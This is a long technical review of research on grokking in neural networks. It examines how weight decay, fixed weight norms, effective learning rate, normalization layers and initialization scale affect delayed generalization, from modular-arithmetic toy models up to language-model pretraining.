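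Weight decay doesn't always prevent the problem. In AdamW, decay and the loss gradient balance when the gap is about ln(1/ε). For the usual ε = 10⁻⁸, that is 18.4, just above the 32-bit threshold. On addition modulo 31 with λ = 1, networks trained with the standard loss had repeated spikes and averaged 94% test accuracy. With the corrected loss, all five runs grokked faster, had no spikes, and reached 100%. Repeating the division run without decay but with the corrected loss would show whether slingshots are useful there.

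### A model in which weight decay gets in the way

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* analyzes a model that groks without decay even under squared loss, which has no margin to maximize indefinitely. Each input contains one useful feature, equal to a small number c times the label y (1 or −1), and d random features z that have nothing to do with the label. The model's output is

f = uv·cy + w·z,

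and gradient flow adjusts u, v and w to fit n examples. The useful feature contributes θ = cuv, which should be 1.

If d is slightly smaller than n, the random features can fit most of the labels by chance. They leave a fraction q of the squared error, roughly 1 − d/n. The useful feature then takes over according to

dθ/dt ≈ 2θ(cq(1 − θ) − λ).

Without decay, θ grows toward 1 on a time scale of 1/(2cq). For n = 400, d = 360 and c = 0.01, q is about 0.1 and the time scale is about 500. The delay occurs because the useful feature is weak and little error is left to drive its growth.

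Weight decay slows this growth and lowers the final value of θ to 1 − λ/(cq). In the same example, θ must exceed about 0.83 for 95% test accuracy, so λ must be below about 0.00017. At λ = 0.001, the model never reached that accuracy, as the theory predicts. A useful feature ten times as strong would raise the limit on λ tenfold.

Decay is harmful here because the generalizing solution requires large weights. With c = 0.01, the product uv has to reach 100, so u² + v² is at least 200. The random features fit most of the labels with a squared norm of only about 9. In Varma and colleagues' terms, the generalizing solution is less efficient. It develops without decay because only it can remove the remaining training error.

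Generalization depends on that remaining error. If d is larger than n, the random features can fit every label exactly. No error is then left for the useful feature to correct, and test accuracy stays near chance.

### Can regression grok without decay?

Kumar and colleagues reported grokking without weight decay in the polynomial regression task, which they trained with plain gradient descent. Yet Boursier and colleagues later wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay.

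The two papers define grokking differently. Boursier and colleagues require the training loss to drop to zero first and stay there while the test loss improves. Squared loss has no gradient at an exact fit, so without decay or noise the weights stop moving and the test loss can't change. Their claim therefore follows almost directly from their definition. Kumar and colleagues require only that the training loss fall much earlier than the test loss. They describe the early fit as imperfect and the training loss as "already low" when feature learning begins, so the loss had not yet reached zero.

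Both claims can be true because how much a nearly fitted model can still change depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss F satisfies the curvature condition that Boursier and colleagues assume, with a minimum curvature of μ, the weights can travel at most about √(2F/μ) farther. When F is 0.0001, this limit is 0.014 if μ is 1, but 1.4 if μ is 0.0001. A model can therefore generalize late, at a very low training loss, without weight decay when the loss is nearly flat in some directions, as in the linear models of Levi and colleagues.

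Label noise can produce grokking even after a network fits the training data exactly. Lyu and colleagues describe a result for the diagonal linear network when fresh random noise is added to the label at every training step. With a small learning rate η, the network first reaches a solution that fits the true labels exactly but predicts badly on new data. The noise then takes on the order of 1/η² steps to move it along the set of exact solutions toward flatter ones, where small changes in the weights raise the loss less. If the target depends on few enough inputs, the test error eventually falls to zero. The claim by Boursier and colleagues therefore also requires that the gradients contain no such noise.

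### Other pressures toward efficient circuits

Varma and colleagues' explanation allows for grokking without weight decay, because it treats decay as an addition to other pressures that already favor efficient circuits. Margin maximization is an obvious candidate for one of these pressures, since it raises the margin relative to the weight norm.

Kumar and colleagues object that in their tasks the generalizing solution had a larger norm than the early solution. But the early solutions had not finished fitting the data, so comparing total norms doesn't show which circuit is more efficient.

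A direct test would be to train classifiers without weight decay, using the corrected cross-entropy, and track the margin divided by ‖w‖^L, where L is the number of layers. In a homogeneous network, this ratio stays the same when all the weights grow by the same factor. If efficiency drives the shift from memorizing to generalizing, the ratio should rise as the generalizing circuit replaces the memorizing one.

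A harder test would be to continue training a network that has grokked on a small part of its data, again without decay, and see whether it ungroks. If other pressures favor the same circuits as decay, the network should lose its ability to generalize below a dataset size similar to the one with decay, though probably much more slowly. Grokking without decay under squared loss would need a separate explanation, because squared loss stops increasing the margin once the outputs match the labels.

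## What happens when the weight norm itself is held fixed?

In most runs with weight decay, the weight norm falls before or while the network generalizes. The smaller norm might cause generalization or result from it, or something else, such as the size of the outputs, might cause both.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports that small networks learning addition modulo 59 grokked at norms between 54.8 and 56.4, whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the table. This narrow range could reflect a threshold, but as in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, anything that happens late in training would happen at about the same norm. Even precise measurements of this pattern therefore can't show whether the norm causes grokking, so researchers have to control the norm to find out.

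### Clamping the norm on addition modulo 59

The same researchers then controlled the norm directly in a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, trained on 40% of the table with AdamW and λ = 1. When the norm was not controlled, this network grokked at a norm of about 54.6. Starting at a fixed step after the network had memorized its training data, they clamped the norm at 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 or 1.30 times this value by rescaling all the weights after every step. They ran 16 random seeds at each level. Runs with the same seed and learning rate were identical until the clamp began, so only the clamp can explain the differences between them.

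| Held norm, relative to the usual norm at grokking | Weight norm | Median steps to grok, η = 0.001 | Median steps to grok, η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every fixed norm, so generalization doesn't require a particular one. But at η = 0.001, a norm about 1.5 times as large made grokking take 19 times as long. Up to 1.25 times the usual norm, the time grew exponentially, roughly doubling each time the norm rose by 10% of its usual value. Beyond that, it grew more slowly.

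At the highest norm and η = 0.001, a few of the 16 networks had not grokked when the runs stopped at 30,000 steps, so that median is slightly too low. In a repeat with 160,000 steps, all 12 networks grokked. None of the original 16 grokked before step 20,000, which was the limit the group had used earlier when it concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

Networks clamped at 1.00 took about as long to generalize as networks without a clamp, so the repeated rescaling doesn't cause the delay by itself. The same exponential pattern appeared for addition modulo 41, 53 and 71. For addition modulo 31, networks held at 0.85 fitted their training data but didn't generalize in time, so a norm can also be too low.

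Weight decay has almost no effect while the norm is clamped, because it shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor and the clamp immediately restores their size. These networks therefore generalized without a falling norm and practically without weight decay. At a fixed norm, cross-entropy can keep falling only if the direction of the weights improves, for example by increasing the margin.

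The clamp also affects the size of the network's outputs. The input passes through three weight matrices, so raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times its usual value makes the logits roughly 1.53³, or 3.6, times as large if the weights keep their direction. Larger logits leave a smaller gradient on examples that the network already classifies correctly, which may explain the delay. Vysogorets and colleagues' example of two networks with very different norms that train identically once the logits and learning rate are rescaled fits this explanation. The clamping experiment shows that the norm affects the delay in a network where it sets the size of the outputs, but doesn't show that the norm would matter if the outputs stayed the same size.

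The researchers argue that no amount of weight decay produces the slow, high-norm runs, but all their comparison runs used λ of 1 or more. They report that unclamped networks with λ = 0.3 grok at a norm of about 63, which matches the 1.15 level. If the time to grok is proportional to 1/λ, these networks need about 4,077/0.3 ≈ 13,600 steps, close to the 13,426 in the table. Weak decay may therefore delay grokking largely by leaving the norm high. On another task, where the label is the product of a few input values, the researchers found that holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening the decay.

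### A single change wears off

Changing the norm once has little effect. The researchers rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the usual norm, then trained normally. The median time to grok stayed within about 15% of the time without rescaling. Starting with smaller weights and then letting the norm change freely didn't speed up grokking either, because the norm drifted back to its usual level. In contrast, holding the norm at levels between 0.90 and 1.15 throughout training changed the time 7.3-fold.

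The norm probably recovers quickly at these settings. With a learning rate of η = 0.001 and weight decay of λ = 1, decay alone undoes a 30% increase in the norm in ln(1.3)/0.001, or about 260 steps, while grokking takes about 4,000. Because a high norm delays grokking only while it lasts, the time to grok can grow exponentially with a norm that is held fixed but only logarithmically with the starting norm.

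In one run, Liu and colleagues removed grokking by starting at 0.8 times the standard weight norm and holding the norm at that value. Holding the norm fixed probably mattered more than starting with a smaller one.

With decay this strong, the starting norm has no lasting influence, because the network loses it well before it generalizes. Much larger starting weights would only delay generalization, unless there were no decay to shrink them. The experiments measured only when the networks generalized, so they don't show whether different starting norms led to different circuits.

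All of this evidence comes from one small group in Hanoi. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the delay formula of Truong and colleagues. The group has released its code and the results for each seed, which makes the experiment easy to repeat.

### The effective learning rate

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, from a team at Google DeepMind, also holds the norm fixed but credits the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. The idea applies most directly to networks whose output stays the same when all the weights double. In such a network, doubling the weight norm halves how far an update of a given size rotates the weights. Adam's steps are roughly of size η, so its effective learning rate is η/‖w‖. For plain gradient descent it is η/‖w‖², because doubling the weights also halves the gradient.

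Researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the addition table modulo 117 for a million steps, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. When they periodically rescaled the weights to their starting norm, the networks generalized quickly and consistently. Networks whose norm could change generalized quickly and consistently only with strong weight decay. The researchers concluded that the effective learning rate, not the norm on its own, is responsible for grokking.

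Another of their experiments is better evidence that the learning rate matters. They kept the norm fixed and trained at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps. When they then raised the rate to 0.01, the features changed quickly and the network grokked. When they raised it only to 0.001, neither happened. The norm was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

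The two groups' results are compatible. In the clamping experiment, too, a higher learning rate sped up grokking at every held norm. An eightfold increase made the networks grok 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast. The DeepMind team held the norm only at its starting value, so they couldn't see the effect of a higher or lower norm. Their rescaling may also have kept the norm unusually low. In the Hanoi group's unclamped networks, the norm rose during memorization and fell only later. Preventing such a rise should speed up grokking whether the norm or the effective learning rate is the cause.

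The effective learning rate alone cannot explain the clamping results. Networks with the highest norm and η = 0.008 had an effective learning rate about five times that of networks with the lowest norm and η = 0.001, yet they took 11 times as long to grok. The likely reason is that doubling the weights of these networks changes their output, so a larger norm makes the logits larger as well as making each update relatively smaller. The DeepMind team's conclusion understates the norm's effect in networks like these.

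### Networks with matching norms

If the weight norm alone determined when a network generalizes, networks with the same norm would generalize at the same time. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo compared such networks on addition modulo 67 in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023). They trained a network until it generalized, removed the smallest 60% of its weights, and reset the rest to their initial values. When retrained, this sparse subnetwork generalized almost as soon as it fitted the training data.

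Removing weights also lowers the norm. To check whether the lower norm explained why the subnetwork generalized sooner, Minegishi and colleagues shrank the starting weights of full networks until their norm matched the subnetwork's. The full networks still generalized much later. Sparsity didn't explain the difference either, because networks with the same number of weights removed by other methods did worse than the original network.

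The subnetwork's small starting norm therefore does not explain its speed. The comparison is weaker evidence about the norm later in training, because Minegishi and colleagues matched only the starting norm and then trained with λ = 1. The clamping results suggest that a network soon loses its starting norm under such strong decay. The subnetwork also had an advantage, because a network that had already solved the task determined which weights to keep.

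In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues took a network that had memorized its training data and removed some of its weights without changing the rest. Test accuracy rose to 92%. This shows that the memorizing network already contained most of a generalizing one, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the weight norm, because removing weights also lowers the norm.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), largely the same group that ran the clamping experiment, matched the norm throughout training in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They trained transformers on addition modulo 97 and replaced 10% of each example's final internal representation with that of another example. This kept the representations from concentrating in a few directions and raised the average time to grok from 14,360 steps to 19,420. They then repeated the experiment while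 rescaling the weights to match the norm of the undisturbed networks, and 28 of 30 networks grokked, after 22,664 steps on average.

The norm is therefore not the only influence on timing. The paper also identifies the concentration of representations, rather than the norm, as the main driver. But mixing in another example's representation also gives the output layer misleading information, which could itself slow learning. The group's two papers emphasize different causes, but their experiments don't conflict, because the delay can have more than one cause.

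### Penalties other than weight decay

The L2 norm, which weight decay reduces, may also be the wrong measure for some tasks. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties of strength β, including the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) and the nuclear norm, which favors low rank. On addition modulo 97, both led to grokking, and lowering β or the learning rate lengthened the delay. With the L1 penalty, the L2 norm increased even though the network generalized.

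This can happen in a model with two weights. Suppose its one training example requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, and the true weights are (0, 1). The solution with the smallest L2 norm is (0.4, 0.8), whose norm is about 0.89. The solution with the smallest L1 norm is the correct one, (0, 1), whose L2 norm is 1. If an L1 penalty moves the model from (0.4, 0.8) to (0, 1), the model generalizes while its L2 norm rises.

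Notsawo and colleagues tested a larger version with 30 training examples and 100 unknown weights, only five of them nonzero. With an L1 penalty, the model fitted its data first and found the true weights much later. With weight decay alone, it could not find them. When the model started with large weights, its test error dropped suddenly late in training because the excess weight decayed, but it ended at a wrong solution. A sudden late drop in test error together with a falling norm is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned the rule.

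They also proved that, under certain conditions on the loss, the delay is proportional to 1/(ηβ) for a broad class of penalties, provided the penalty favors a solution that generalizes. The 1/λ law is therefore not specific to weight decay. An L1 penalty, for example, moves each weight toward zero by ηβ per step, so with η = 0.1 and β = 0.00001, removing an unwanted weight of 0.1 takes 100,000 steps.

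The architecture can replace the penalty. When Notsawo and colleagues wrote each of the 100 weights as a product of several factors, gradient descent could recover the sparse solution without any penalty, as long as the factors started small. In that model, initialization scale affects both which solution training reaches and how long it takes.

### A norm pushed upward on MNIST

In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) repeated the MNIST set-up of Liu and colleagues with α = 8, but added −δ‖w‖² to the loss to make the weight norm rise. With δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the network still generalized late, while its norm kept increasing.

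The reward is tiny, but AdamW can amplify it. Once the gradient of the original loss has vanished, the reward's gradient for a weight w has size 4 × 10⁻¹⁰w. Adam divides this by ε, usually 10⁻⁸, so the weight grows by 0.04ηw per step. Weight decay, which Golechha left on at λ = 0.01, removes only 0.01ηw per step, so the reward can be about four times as strong as the decay.

Golechha's run confirms that a network can grok without a falling norm, as Jiang and colleagues found on MNIST and Kumar and colleagues found on modular addition. Golechha concludes that the weight norm doesn't cause grokking, but it may still affect the timing. In the clamping experiment, a high norm delayed grokking but didn't prevent it, so a network that generalizes late at a high norm may be late because of the norm. To measure that effect on MNIST, Golechha would have had to hold the norm at several levels and compare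 how long the network took to generalize.

It is also unclear how much this MNIST set-up has in common with grokking on arithmetic. Chou and colleagues retrained only the output layer at different points in training to measure how useful the network's internal representation was. During the long delay before test accuracy rose, the representation got worse on MNIST but gradually improved on arithmetic. They attribute the late rise on MNIST to a poorly adjusted output layer. With standard starting weights and the full training set, the delay disappeared.

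### When normalization layers cancel the norm

Many transformers use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of an example's activations, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each result by a learned factor. If larger weights in earlier layers double all the activations, the division cancels the change, so the total weight norm can vary widely without affecting what the network computes. The output layer's weights come after the last normalization, so their size still determines the size of the logits.

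The Hanoi group's measurements on one-layer transformers fit this. With layer normalization, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training sets of different sizes, but the output layer's norm varied by only 3–5%. Holding the output layer's norm above its usual value delayed grokking by at most about a factor of two, and holding the norm of earlier layers fixed had a similar effect. The output layer's norm is therefore useful for predicting when the network will grok, but controlling it changes the timing little.

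When the researchers removed layer normalization, the strong effect of the total norm returned. The median time rose from 718 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm to 6,608 at 1.00 and 73,966 at 1.15. The dependence was about twice as steep as in the network without attention.

Normalization can also make a fixed norm harmful. When the DeepMind team added layer normalization to their fixed-norm transformer, it stopped generalizing. They explain that layer normalization enlarges the inputs to the attention mechanism, which then concentrates on too few inputs and becomes hard to train. A fixed-norm network cannot compensate by shrinking its attention weights, as a network with a free norm can. Applying weight decay to the learned factors of the normalization layers solved the problem. A high effective learning rate is therefore not always enough for grokking.

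Another approach is to fix the size of both the activations and the output weights, which limits the logits. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) rescaled a transformer's activations throughout the network and its output weights for each answer to length 1, then multiplied the result by a constant. Without weight decay, ten such networks generalized after an average of 820 passes through the training data. Fixing only the output weights did not remove the delay in generalizing.

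*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) tested these changes separately and together on addition modulo 113, with ten networks for each combination. With λ = 1, two of the ten ordinary transformers grokked within 50,000 passes. With the same weight decay and fixed-length activations, all ten did, after 4,500 passes on average. Without weight decay, none of the networks with fixed-length activations generalized when the output layer's weights could grow freely. When those weights also had a fixed length and no logit could exceed 10, all ten generalized, after 1,240 passes on average.

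In these networks, weight decay was unnecessary for generalization once something else limited the logits. In related runs without decay, Hampton and colleagues replaced the fixed-length activations with layer normalization, and no network generalized. Layer normalization initially gives a list of 128 activations a length of about √128, or 11.3, instead of 1, so the logits can be about 11 times as large. Hampton and colleagues can't separate the effect of the fixed length from that of the change in output scale, so they don't claim that the fixed length itself speeds up grokking.

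## Do the same two settings matter in larger models and other tasks?

Most of the experiments so far used small networks trained on arithmetic tables, with many passes through the same data. Language models are much larger and are usually trained on each piece of text only once or a few times. The closest evidence on cases in between comes from transformers that learn to combine simple operations.

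### Learning single operations or whole pairs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, gave transformers sequences of nine tokens. Each sequence contained a number followed by two symbols, and the other tokens were irrelevant numbers. Each symbol stood for one of four operations (+5, +1, −2 or −8), and the transformer had to apply both operations to the number in order. For 23 followed by the symbols for +5 and +1, the answer is 29.

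Four operations form 16 ordered pairs. Zhang and colleagues withheld one pair, −8 followed by −2, from training. They trained the network to give a wrong answer for the reverse pair, x − 6 instead of x − 10. A network that had learned what each operation does would answer x − 10 for the withheld pair, while one that had learned each pair as a unit, regardless of order, would answer x − 6.

The size of the starting weights strongly affected which answer the network gave, with small weights favoring x − 10 and larger ones favoring x − 6. Zhang and colleagues controlled this size with an initialization rate γ, which gives the starting weights in a layer with d inputs a standard deviation of d^(−γ). The standard choice is γ = 0.5, and a higher γ means smaller weights. With d = 400, γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.7 correspond to initialization scales α of about 3.3 and 0.3. Deep networks with the largest starting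 weights did badly even on new examples of the pairs in the training data.

The two answers came from different mechanisms. In a two-layer network that answered x − 10, the first layer combined the number with each operation separately, and the second layer combined the results. In one that answered x − 6, the first layer combined the two operations, and the second layer combined the result with the number.

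In a follow-up, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the group dropped the wrong answers and withheld both orders of −2 and −8. They trained ten-layer GPT-2-type networks with weight decay λ = 0.01 and a range of starting weight sizes. Networks with large starting weights failed even on new examples of familiar pairs. Those with mid-sized ones handled familiar pairs but not the withheld ones, and those with small starting weights handled both.

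Stronger weight decay had a similar effect to smaller starting weights. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues kept the standard initialization and varied λ from 0.003 to 0.3. Stronger decay and a higher learning rate each made the network more likely to apply the two operations correctly to a withheld pair.

### A fixed training budget

These experiments show that the two settings can affect which solution a network reaches in a given time. They don't show whether the difference is permanent, because the runs ended after 210 passes through the data.

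At λ = 0.01, training was too short for weight decay to shrink the weights much. Training made 210 passes over 900,000 examples in batches of 2,048, which takes about 92,000 steps. The learning rate in the 2024 set-up averaged roughly 0.00013, so decay alone would shrink the weights by only about 11% at λ = 0.01, but by a factor of about 37 at λ = 0.3. The sweep therefore compares networks that kept much of their starting scale with networks whose decay was strong enough to remove most of it. With longer training, networks with weak decay might also learn each operation, but neither paper tests this.

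Zhang and colleagues also tried more natural tasks. COGS, a test of sentence interpretation, includes sentences built by rules that differ from those in the training data. With 20,000 training examples, networks with small starting weights and strong decay and networks with large starting weights and weak decay both scored above 99% on familiar sentence patterns, but the first group did considerably better on the new patterns. This comparison changes both settings at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

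In GPT-2 Medium models trained for 40 billion tokens on ordinary text and code, smaller starting weights led to better predictions by the end of training. The advantage appeared after about 2 billion tokens on code alone, but took about 30 billion on a mixture of code and Wikipedia, so stopping that second comparison at 20 billion would have hidden it.

### In-context learning that fades

Weight decay can also determine whether a network keeps a general solution it has already learned. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied in-context learning, the ability to use examples in the input to solve a new task without changing any weights.

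A 12-layer transformer received eight handwritten characters with their labels and had to predict the label of a ninth. In training, the context always included examples of the ninth character's class, so the network could copy the label from there. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels instead. Tests on sequences with randomly reassigned labels showed which strategy it was using, because only the context could help.

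The network first learned to use the context. As training continued for up to 50 million steps, it gradually lost this ability and relied on memorized labels instead, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped training at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak. Singh, Chan and colleagues call this change the opposite of grokking because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one.

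An L2 penalty slowed the fading of in-context learning and, at a suitable strength, seemed to eliminate it for as long as training ran. The researchers infer that copying from the context needs a smaller weight norm than memorizing the labels. This fits the circuit-efficiency explanation, but they did not measure each circuit's norm separately. With a penalty above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, and the network did not memorize the labels either.

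They also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. In-context learning still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers, but persisted better when they applied it to the layers that process each position separately or to those that encode the images. Earlier research had found that the layers that process each position separately store much of what a transformer memorizes, so these results support the idea that memorizing competes with in-context learning.

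In these long runs, weight decay changed which solution the network ended with. Singh, Chan and colleagues did not vary the initialization scale. They also did not train full language models, so the idea that such models risk losing in-context learning through long training is an extrapolation.

### What weight decay does when text is new

A language model that sees each text once cannot fit a fixed training set long before it generalizes, because its loss on each new batch already measures how well it predicts unseen text. Normalization layers also weaken the connection between a model's weight norm and its output. Practitioners can choose starting weights and learning rates that keep very wide networks learning features, as in μP, which Karkada associates with the rich regime. These differences make a long lazy period after memorization unlikely, but initialization scale and weight decay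 can still matter.

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on between 10,000 and 5 million images. They kept the total amount of training fixed, so the number of passes over the data ranged from 500 down to one. Weight decay helped both with 500 passes and with a single pass.

In training with many passes over the data, the weight norm did not explain the benefit of weight decay. Some classifiers trained at different learning rates ended with the same norm and training loss but different test errors. D'Angelo and colleagues propose that decay keeps the training loss from getting too close to zero, so random differences between batches continue to move the weights toward solutions that generalize better.

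"Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?" found that weight decay did not reduce overfitting in language models trained for nearly one pass over the data. It acted like a change in the effective learning rate, which lowered the training loss. It also made training in the low-precision bfloat16 format more stable.

Later experiments suggest that the benefit of weight decay depends on the length of training. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports no benefit in one pass over 96 billion tokens, and its billion-parameter models learned faster without weight decay. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), λ = 0.5 usually beat 0.1 in shorter runs but lost its advantage at 16.8 billion tokens. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the best value was above 0.1 with 20 training tokens per parameter,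 but with 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave a lower validation loss than 0.3 or 1.0.

This trend would make sense if total shrinkage matters, since shrinkage grows with both λ and the number of steps. However, none of these comparisons tests whether a model would switch from memorizing to generalizing.

### What changes when text repeats

Language models can overfit when trained repeatedly on a small amount of text. Stronger weight decay then helps, which makes this case more like the small experiments. For left-to-right language models, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that the common setting λ = 0.1 did not prevent overfitting and that results improved steadily as λ increased to 0.5.

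*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best weight decay was even higher, at 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters and 16 passes, and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion parameters and 8 passes. With strong decay, the validation loss fell slowly at first and then fell below that of a run with weak decay. The training loss also fell slowly at first, so the late improvement, though it may look like grokking, did not follow an early fit to the training data.

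*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the validation loss of an ordinary language model trained on 100 million unique tokens fell from 3.88 to 3.42 after changes to weight decay, learning rate, and the number of passes over the data. The paper isolates weight decay better in its test on diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of predicting text from left to right. Increasing weight decay without changing the other settings lowered their loss from 3.60 to 3.48.

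D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regularizer. The experiments with repeated text show that it can reduce overfitting in language models, but they don't show whether it does so by limiting the weight norm or by changing the path of training.

### Varying both settings in language models

*Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. The researchers trained language models with 180 million parameters on 40 billion tokens, using every combination of five initialization rates and three weight decay strengths. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, the starting weights would range from about 16 times the standard size to about a thirtieth of it. The table gives each model's average benchmark score in percent.

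| λ | γ = 0.1 (largest weights) | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 (standard) | γ = 0.8 | γ = 1.0 (smallest weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 31.4 | 31.8 |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 31.1 | 32.2 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| 1.0 | 35.4 | 35.8 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

With weight decay λ = 0.1, smaller starting weights raised the average by up to 2.7 points. Increasing λ to 1 at the standard initialization added 3.3 points. At λ = 1, the initialization scale made almost no difference, and all five models ended with similarly small weight norms. This agrees with the results from small networks, where strong decay soon removed the influence of the starting norm.

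The scores need some caution because many are close to what guessing would produce. The published averages also differ by up to about a point from the means of the eight listed task scores, although those means show the same pattern.

The group's largest models had 2.4 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the model with γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 solved 52.8% of school math problems, and the one with γ = 0.58 and λ = 1 solved 63.8%. The second model's starting weights were more than half the standard size, so stronger decay probably accounts for much of the gain. Another model with λ = 1 and much smaller starting weights (γ = 1) had a slightly lower average score than the second model, 50.4% compared with 50.9%, and its training was less stable.

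A later paper, *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), found a larger role for initialization. It compared γ = 0.5 with γ = 1 in single-pass training. Smaller starting weights lowered the validation loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion.

They traced this shrinking benefit partly to the normalization layers, which divide activations by √(v + ε), where v is the activations' mean square and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In a layer of width 2,048, γ = 1 gives v of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the usual ε of 10⁻⁵ largely determines the divisor. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² reduced the larger model's loss by about 0.038 at γ = 1 but by only 0.001 at γ = 0.5. Small starting weights also made the model attend too much to the first token, and a change to the attention mechanism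 corrected this.

With both changes, small starting weights still helped as the models grew. At 1.5 billion parameters, the average benchmark score rose from 22.5% at γ = 0.5 to 25.0% at γ = 1. But even smaller starting weights (γ above 1) raised the loss, because each layer then changed its input too little early in training.

Hang and colleagues found that with small starting weights, the rows of the weight matrices first aligned in a few directions and later spread out. They suggest this favors simple rules over memorization. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) proposes a related mechanism, in which the labels that occur with each token shape its embedding and so affect which tasks the model learns easily.

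These papers are direct evidence that initialization scale can affect language models with over a billion parameters. They don't show that initialization scale causes or removes a delay between memorizing and generalizing. The 2026 comparison also leaves open whether strong weight decay would again cancel most of the effect. Most of the evidence on initialization in language models comes from overlapping teams at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

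### Looking for grokking during pretraining

Researchers looking for grokking in a language model need a substitute for the usual split between training and test data. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) examines ten evenly spaced checkpoints from the training of OLMoE, an existing language model. It measures memorization by the loss on samples from the training text and generalization by performance on math, code, commonsense and specialist questions.

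The two measurements involve different tasks, so a gap between them is harder to interpret than in modular addition. A model may learn to predict a math text before it can solve a related problem, even without memorizing the text. The analysis also focuses on examples that the model eventually answers correctly and consistently, which makes late improvement easier to find. All the checkpoints come from one training run, so they cannot show the effect of changing initialization scale or weight decay.

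*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tests five grammatical phenomena in models with 35 to 130 million parameters. It divides the test examples by the models' exposure to related material in the training text, so that one group stands in for training data and the other for unseen data. Accuracy consistently became high on the first group before the second. But the models may have seen the relevant grammatical rule used in other sentences, so this is a weaker test of generalization than testing on unseen cells of an addition table.

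The grammar study compares model sizes and phenomena but does not test whether initialization scale or weight decay causes the delay. A direct test would train models that differ only in these two settings and measure the delay on the same grammatical examples. Until someone runs that test, the claim that these settings control grokking in language-model pretraining is an extrapolation from smaller networks.
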